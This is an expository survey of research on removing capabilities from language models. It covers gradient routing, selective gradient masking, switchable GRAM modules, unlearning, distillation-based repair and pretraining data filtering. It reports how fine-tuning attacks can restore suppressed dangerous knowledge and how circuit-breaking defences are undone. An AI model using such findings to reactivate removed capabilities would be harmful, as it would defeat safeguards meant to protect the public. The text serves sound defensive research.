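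### Choosing which weights may learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a less rigid separation. In *gradient routing*, a text can pass through the whole network, but its label determines which weights learn from it. During training, each chosen activation $a$ becomes

$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the training signal. The result is always $a$, so the network's output doesn't change. If $m=1$, the signal passes back through the activation as usual, and if $m=0$, it does not. The developer sets $m$ separately for each kind of data.

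To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues train the model from scratch with extra neurons and have text labelled as related to that capability update mainly those neurons. They then delete the neurons and briefly fine-tune the model to repair the damage.

A developer who has labels could instead leave the labelled text out of training, which is called data filtering. Labels are never complete, so a filtered model still learns from whatever the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues found that a routed model learns much of this unlabelled material in the removable part, an effect they call *absorption*.

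A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network outputs $(u+v)x$, where $u$ belongs to the core and $v$ to a removable module. Both start at 0, and the correct output is $x$, so training must bring $u+v$ to 1. Labelled examples update only $v$, and unlabelled examples update both weights equally. If half the examples have labels and the two kinds alternate in small steps, $v$ grows about twice as fast as $u$. It ends at about 2/3 and $u$ at about 1/3, so deleting the module removes about two-thirds of the answer. If a filter discarded the labelled half instead, the core would still learn the whole answer from the other half.

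The module contributes to the network's answers on unlabelled examples, which reduces the error and leaves the core less to learn. In a real network, the module's early lead may also grow, because a weight learns faster when the weights it works with are already strong, as in the induction circuit.

### Evidence for absorption

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and let the word "California" affect only one dimension of the residual stream across the middle layers. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted those words.

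They then tried to remove a small model's ability to predict stories about forests and trees, after training it on children's stories. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other stories. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

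Separate experts did not show absorption. If any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. The other expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories, so it predicted forest stories better than the forest expert did. Absorption seems to require the removable part to be active when the network processes unlabelled text.

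In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to target neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons damaged predictions of ordinary web text more than predictions of virology text, so the module could not at first be removed cleanly. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents, the model's loss was higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. That makes the right word about 17 per cent less probable on average in virology text and about 3 per cent less probable in web text. The effect was modest, but it was nearly as large when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

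Routing also worked in a simple game where an agent crossed a grid to reach either a diamond or a ghost. The researchers revealed which one it had reached in only some of the games, and the agent could see which games these were. Ordinary training on rewards taught it to avoid ghosts in those games but to approach nearby ghosts in the others. Routing trained one expert for each target, and using only the diamond expert corrected the tendency to approach ghosts. With 5 per cent of squares under supervision, routing did about as well as the other methods with 30 per cent.

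### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, *selective gradient masking*, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the topic to be removed. The training data falls into three groups.

| Training text | Weights that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | All | Reserved weights only |
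| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All but the reserved weights | All but the reserved weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the last row of the table prepares the network for this by running it without those weights.

The earlier version blocked the training signal at certain activations, which also changed the signal reaching weights in earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues calculate the full signal for every weight and then discard the updates they don't want, so the reserved weights receive the same signal as in ordinary training.

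They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model without its reserved weights predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The ratio of these two token counts, 0.7 per cent, is the *leakage*. It understates the share of Spanish the model retained, because a model learns most from its first examples of a language. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

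The experiment also gave more direct evidence of absorption. With all masking turned off, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly new texts would update each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish texts mainly updated the reserved weights, and English texts mainly updated the unreserved weights. However, the unreserved weights received updates of similar size from both languages, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The model was trained with perfect labels, so the result shows that an established module absorbs more of the same material, but not how a module forms when labels are poor.

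### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues next trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They used labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the labeling errors were realistic. For example, an article on medicine could contain a lot of biology without a biology label. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

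The table converts each model's loss into an equivalent reduction in training computation. A figure of 38 per cent means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38 per cent less computation.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

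The negative figures occur because the computation saved by filtering was used to train on more general text. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserved much more of the neighbouring subjects, with a small loss of general knowledge. It still damaged the neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did.

To test relearning, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. A model treated with an ordinary unlearning method needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. By this measure, zeroing the reserved weights came close to erasing what the masked model had learned, because it relearned biology no faster than models that had never trained on biology articles.

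The masked model was also slightly less capable overall, which could have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with an earlier version of the weakly filtered model with about the same general ability. Both models took about the same time to recover fully, but the masked model improved faster at first. The researchers think some of its biology knowledge was easier to recover, which would mean the method had suppressed that part instead of erasing it.

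Better isolation weakened the model's performance on biology even when the reserved weights were on. Only those few weights could learn from biology articles, and before the researchers zeroed them, an ordinary model would have matched that performance with 85 per cent less computation. With less strict masking and more reserved neurons, an ordinary model would have needed 30 per cent less computation to match it with the weights on, and 88 per cent less with them off.

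### Several switches in one model

Roland and colleagues try to make both positions of the switch useful, and to put several switches in one model. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each MLP layer in their models computes

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core and the other $E_i$ are smaller modules, one for each special domain. Each $m_i$ is 0 or 1, and $m_1$ is always 1.

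When a training batch comes from a special domain, such as virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with a chosen probability, which was one half in the main experiments. When the batch is general text, the core runs and learns, and there is a separate chosen probability, one fifth in the main experiments, that a random module also runs and learns.

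The results use a *compute ratio*, which compares a model's loss with the learning curve of an ordinary model trained on everything:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{steps the ordinary model needs to reach this model's loss}}{\text{steps the ordinary model needs to reach its own final loss}}$$

Roland and colleagues fit the ordinary model's loss after $s$ steps with a curve of the form $A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$. Suppose $s_0=0$, $\alpha=0.1$ and the loss is 3.00 after 10,000 steps. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.15 after about 6,100 steps, so a second model with that loss has a compute ratio of $(3.00/3.15)^{10}$, or 0.61. In this example, a ratio of 0.61 corresponds to a loss only 5 per cent higher, so it doesn't mean that 39 per cent of the knowledge has gone.

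The ratio for a removed domain is best compared with a filtered model's ratio rather than with 0. A model that was never trained on virology papers can still predict much of their text from what it learned about English and general science.

### Does removal match filtering?

Roland and colleagues first tested the method on short stories in 48 categories, four of which had their own modules. The last column of the table gives the ratio for removed categories after brief retraining on stories from those categories. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that a developer applies after training.

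| Method | General stories | Kept categories | Removed categories | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM performed close to filtering on every measure, including the relearning test. DEMix did badly on all of them, which Roland and colleagues attribute to its lack of a shared core.

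They also varied the two probabilities. When the core never learned from the special categories, the ratio was 0.88 for kept categories and 0.69 for removed ones. When it always learned from them, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Letting the core learn from the special categories helped the model learn but made removing modules less effective, the same trade-off that Shilov and colleagues found.

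The other probability, that a module is on during training on general stories, affects whether the core works both with and without modules. When it was 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on, because the module interfered with it. When it was 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them. Moderate values avoided both problems.

The main test trained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering, which required training five separate models to provide the same choices. A rival method did about as well. It trained the core on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, or *adapter*, for each domain. When Roland and colleagues swapped the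 two kinds of add-on in smaller models, the results depended on how they trained the modules and hardly at all on how they built them.

### Combinations and partial settings

The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. GRAM's virology performance stayed about the same when the other three modules were also on, although the model had never run with all four on during training. Performance generally fell when several adapters were on together, and Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM's modules combine better. When they increased the number of special categories in the story model from 4 to 20, kept and removed categories still differed, though removal became somewhat weaker.

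The switch can also work as a dial. The researchers replaced a module's 0 or 1 with a weight $t$ between them, so that the layer's output was

$$\text{core}(x)+t\cdot\text{module}(x)$$

As $t$ increased from 0 to 1, the model's compute ratio on the module's domain rose steadily to about 1, reaching 0.98 for virology. Performance on general text hardly changed. A company that runs the model on its own computers can control $t$, but it would have to delete the module before releasing the weights, since anyone with a full copy could set $t$ back to 1.

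### When half the labels are missing

In another test, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. For unlabelled batches, the core and all the modules ran and learned. With every module off, GRAM's ratio on the special domains, where lower is better, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below their 0.99.

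The filter treated unlabelled virology as general text, so the whole model learned from it. In GRAM, the virology module was active for the same text and had already specialised, so absorption is a plausible explanation, though Roland and colleagues did not test it directly.

They also had to make the modules much smaller for this test. They measured the model only with all the modules off, so the result doesn't show how well the modules worked when on. The missing labels also did not depend on how hard a text was to classify. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual or disguised material, which might resemble the labelled text less and so be harder to absorb. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence on that point, though it used a smaller model.

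### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, with more data for the larger ones, and kept only virology among the special domains. In both GRAM and filtered models, the ratio for the removed domains fell as the models grew, while general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, whereas larger ones also learn details found only in the special texts. If so, a larger model would miss more of what it could have learned when those texts are left out.

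Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the test was easier for them to pass because the attacker always had about half a million tokens from each domain. That was roughly a fifth of the domain's original training text for the smallest model and about 0.2 per cent for the largest. An attacker given more text for larger models might do better.

The result for kept knowledge at 5 billion parameters is unreliable. GRAM's virology ratio was well above the trend, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in training. In the smaller models, all the small batches in one update followed the same routing rule. At 5 billion parameters, the researchers mixed different kinds of batch within an update and kept each module's learning separate. This strengthened what the modules learned, but they still showed the model three or four times the normal amount of special text, an amount meant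 to compensate for the old procedure.

A comparison at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Switching to the new procedure raised GRAM's ratio for kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio for removed domains barely changed, going from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly therefore gives more reason to doubt the trend for kept knowledge than the trend for removal. However, the two largest sizes had only one training run each, and the 200-million comparison also had only one.

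### What the tests leave out

The special domains in these experiments, such as virology papers and Lisp code, were fairly easy to separate by source. Dangerous knowledge may overlap much more with useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Routing can't remove the shared knowledge without damaging both, though the researchers hope it can reduce the damage.

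All the main results from language models are also based on loss. Loss usually predicts performance on practical tasks, but it averages over every word, and a dangerous task might depend on a few facts that barely affect the average. Shilov and colleagues checked that the increase in loss was spread over many biology words instead of coming from a few extreme ones. That makes a superficial effect less likely, but their models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities.

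Nobody knows yet whether a module built in pretraining stays separate when developers later train the model to follow instructions. That training could teach the core information that had been stored only in the module, or make the core depend on the module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing during later training, with models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It collects the unwanted behaviour in a removable adapter, which plays a role similar to the instruction in inoculation prompting. This suggests that routing is practical in larger models, but it doesn't show whether a module built in pretraining would survive later training.

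### Would modules form without labels?

These experiments show that a network can keep some of its knowledge in removable parts and perform almost as well as an ordinary one. If ordinary networks are less modular, this may be because the training loss does little to favor modularity, and probably not because modularity would make them much worse at their task.

Absorption suggests that modules could partly maintain themselves. Once a part of the network has specialised, ordinary training on similar text strengthens it, even without labels. In a network trained without any labels, a random early advantage might determine which part specialises, much as random starting values decide which attention head takes over a feature in the theory of Nguyen and colleagues. But chance could also split one topic across many parts of the network, and training would then strengthen each of them.

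Attempts to encourage modules to form without labels have had mixed results. Roland and colleagues cite evidence that networks that learn which expert to use do not reliably separate domains. They also cite work by Golechha and colleagues, who trained networks to form clusters that interact little. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks.

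The modules in GRAM also differ from the subroutines of the program hypothesis. Roland and colleagues looked at a few example sentences word by word. Without the virology module, the model became worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral", but hardly worse at grammar. The module seems to hold knowledge of a topic, while the methods every topic needs remain in the core. Removing virology successfully is therefore weak evidence about whether the core contains a reusable adder. One could test that by routing a set of labelled sums to a module, deleting it, and checking whether the model could still add in unlabelled tables and citations.

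## Removing a capability so that it stays removed

The tests of removable modules used as their standard a model that had never trained on the removed texts, which is also the usual standard for erasure. If developers retrain a model from scratch without the data to be forgotten, nothing the new model can do comes from that data. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so unlearning methods try to reach the same result with less. Most evaluations compare the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models right after unlearning, but models that agree then can still behave differently once training resumes.

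### Same answers, different features

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that a single training step can break the agreement between a retrained network's outputs and an unlearned network's. They treat a network as a set of features followed by a *head*, the last layer of weights, which turns features into outputs. Suppose the retrained network represents picture A as (1, 0) and picture B as (0, 1), while the unlearned network represents both as (1, 0). If both heads have the weights (1, 1), both networks output 1 for both pictures. A training step on A might then add a tenth of A's features to each head, changing its weights to (1.1, 1). The retrained network still outputs 1 for B, but the unlearned network now outputs 1.1.

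Unlearning may have to add features as well as remove them. Dolgova and colleagues constructed data in which a shortcut always predicts the right label and a second clue is less reliable. In one version, the clue points weakly to the right label in 99 per cent of examples, with a strength of 0.01, and strongly to the wrong one in the rest, with a strength of 0.99. The two effects cancel ($0.99\times0.01=0.01\times0.99$), so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the 1 per cent, the clue becomes useful, and a network retrained on the remaining examples eventually relies on it almost entirely. The original network never learned the clue, so removing features can't turn it into the retrained one.

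Some unlearning methods never make this change. Training on random labels for the forget set, even when combined with fine-tuning on the retained data, leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the new feature in this example. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance but can take nearly as long as retraining. The researchers designed the data to produce the cancellation, so the example shows only what can happen.

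They then removed 20 of the 100 classes in a standard set of photographs and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining. Most methods did well on the usual tests, but none produced features close to those of the retrained networks on the forgotten images. Some hardly changed the original network's features, while others changed them in the wrong direction.

These differences affected later training. Dolgova and colleagues froze each network's features and trained a new head to recognise flowers. The retrained network scored 90.3 per cent, and one unlearned with random labels scored 75.5 per cent. The original network, before any unlearning, scored 89.7 per cent, so high accuracy on flowers is not evidence of forgetting. For one of the unlearning methods, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not. In another test, they trained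 new heads on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones. Networks whose features differed more from the retrained network's generally also differed more from it in accuracy on all the forgotten images.

A close match to a model trained without the data matters most to someone who wants their own records removed. A developer removing weapons knowledge might accept different features as long as the model relearns that knowledge slowly.

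### Copying outputs into new weights

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to separate what a model outputs from what its weights contain. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a teacher on only the English half. They then trained two students, one starting as the bilingual model and the other with random weights, to match the teacher's outputs on both languages.

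Both students learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the student that had started as the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The result was similar when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

The students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights. Training a model to change its outputs can leave hidden computations in place, but a student with random weights starts without them. The suppressed module from the earlier example, with its bias of −10, outputs 1 for every input up to 5. A student trained on those inputs only has to output 1, so training doesn't push it to learn the hidden weight of 2. But if the training data includes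 the input 6, the teacher outputs 3 and the student starts to learn the function, because distillation passes on any behavior that still shows in the teacher's outputs.

Developers rarely have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Students of poor teachers benefited less. In the arithmetic test, the least successful unlearning method kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for the best method, and left 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3 per cent. Its student was also less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) similarly reports that copying a teacher badly damaged by gradient ascent led to weak unlearning and a loss of general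 knowledge.

### Paying for part of a new model

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The student starts with the weights

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, an old weight of 2 and a random weight of 0.5 give $0.4\times2+0.06\times0.5=0.83$. In the language and arithmetic tests, distillation continued until the student recovered 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on retained data or had seen all the pretraining data once.

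Raising $\alpha$ made relearning slower, but the repair required more computation. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to that computation, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only when $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered less, and shrinking the old weights could work without adding any noise.

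At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. That is still a lot of computation to add to the original training run. The larger reduction may be in labelling, because UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

UNDO worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed the model's relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity but lowered its general knowledge score by 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original pretraining.

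Distillation might also pass on more than the outputs seem to contain. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a teacher's trait, such as a preference, from unrelated outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that theory predicts this when the student starts close enough to the teacher, which could be a problem for a lightly damaged student. Starting from random weights may not prevent it either, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that teacher and student need not share starting weights or even an architecture. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work in which distillation carried information about memorised examples the student never saw, which is a concern for private data. However, the trait was active in the teacher in the subliminal-learning experiments,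 whereas unlearning suppresses the capability before distillation. The slow relearning of Korean and arithmetic suggests that distillation passed on little of those capabilities in those tests.

### Leaving the data out

The most direct way to avoid hidden knowledge in a model is never to train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the full version, a small language model then classified the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. A stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

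To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading. However, all the models were weak for their size, and the researchers measured dangerous knowledge only with relatively harmless substitute questions.

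Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit-breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous text, but did not bring back knowledge in the filtered models. A company that adapts a suppressed model to its own documents could therefore restore a dangerous capability by accident.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit-breaking made them worse at this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. Filtering also seems better suited to precise knowledge than to tendencies such as toxicity, because a particular laboratory method may appear in only a few documents, while a model can learn rudeness from almost any part of its training data.

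### Finer filters and larger obstacles

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They either stopped the model from learning to predict the medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With replacement, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology.

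Recovering medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after unlearning. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The studies used different subjects, filters and measures of recovery, so no single figure describes how much protection filtering gives.

Even a small increase in labeling errors made token filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more useful text. In both this study and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which excluded viral proteins from its training data, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

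In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning even harder than the retraining yardstick requires. They pretrained a model on filtered text, regularly interrupting the training with gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The filtered model had little medical knowledge to lose, so the extra delay may come from an obstacle to learning, like the bias that kept gradient descent from reopening the suppressed module. Someone who found such an obstacle might remove it more easily than fine-tuning can, so the delay doesn't show that more knowledge is gone.

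### Choosing between a gate, suppression and erasure

| Option | Cost to the developer | What reverses it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | A training run designed to form modules | Opening the gate | Hosted models with some trusted users |
| Suppression | Brief training of a finished model | Light fine-tuning, sometimes a prompt | Behaviour that would do little harm if it returned |
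| Erasure | Filtering before training, or extensive distillation afterwards | Learning the capability again | Released weights |

A gate suits a hosted model, but it works only if the company identifies its users correctly and keeps the weights secure. Because the company can't recall weights once it releases them, it would have to delete the dangerous modules first, as Roland and colleagues suggest. Whether deletion comes close to erasure depends on how much of the capability the core has learned, so the company would still need to test how easily the model relearns it.

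The main argument for full erasure is that released weights give attackers unlimited attempts to reactivate a disabled capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a later user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. Filtering also takes little compute if the developer plans it before training. Erasing a capability from a finished model takes much more, because the developer must either retrain the model or distill it on a similar scale.

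The argument against accepting that tradeoff is that it may not delay a determined attacker for long. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks that took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, noting that the dangerous-knowledge datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. If the necessary papers are easy to find, an attacker can put them in the prompt. But that attacker could also read them without the model, so the model would add less to the danger.

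Erasure also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it. Rathi and Radford propose releasing a filtered model to the public and a fuller version to trusted users, which the developer could train without starting from scratch. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge in a database that only trusted users' models can search. Access would then be controlled outside the network, so granting it to one user would not put the knowledge into the weights.

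Erasure seems most justified, despite the benefits it loses, for released models and for dangerous knowledge that comes from a fairly small, identifiable set of texts. For a hosted model, keeping the capability but tightly restricting access to it preserves more of the benefit. Unwanted traits are harder to remove, because filtering may not prevent them and a trait that training has only suppressed may return even if no one tries to restore it. A developer who relies on suppression therefore has to test for the trait again after each later round of training, even on harmless data.
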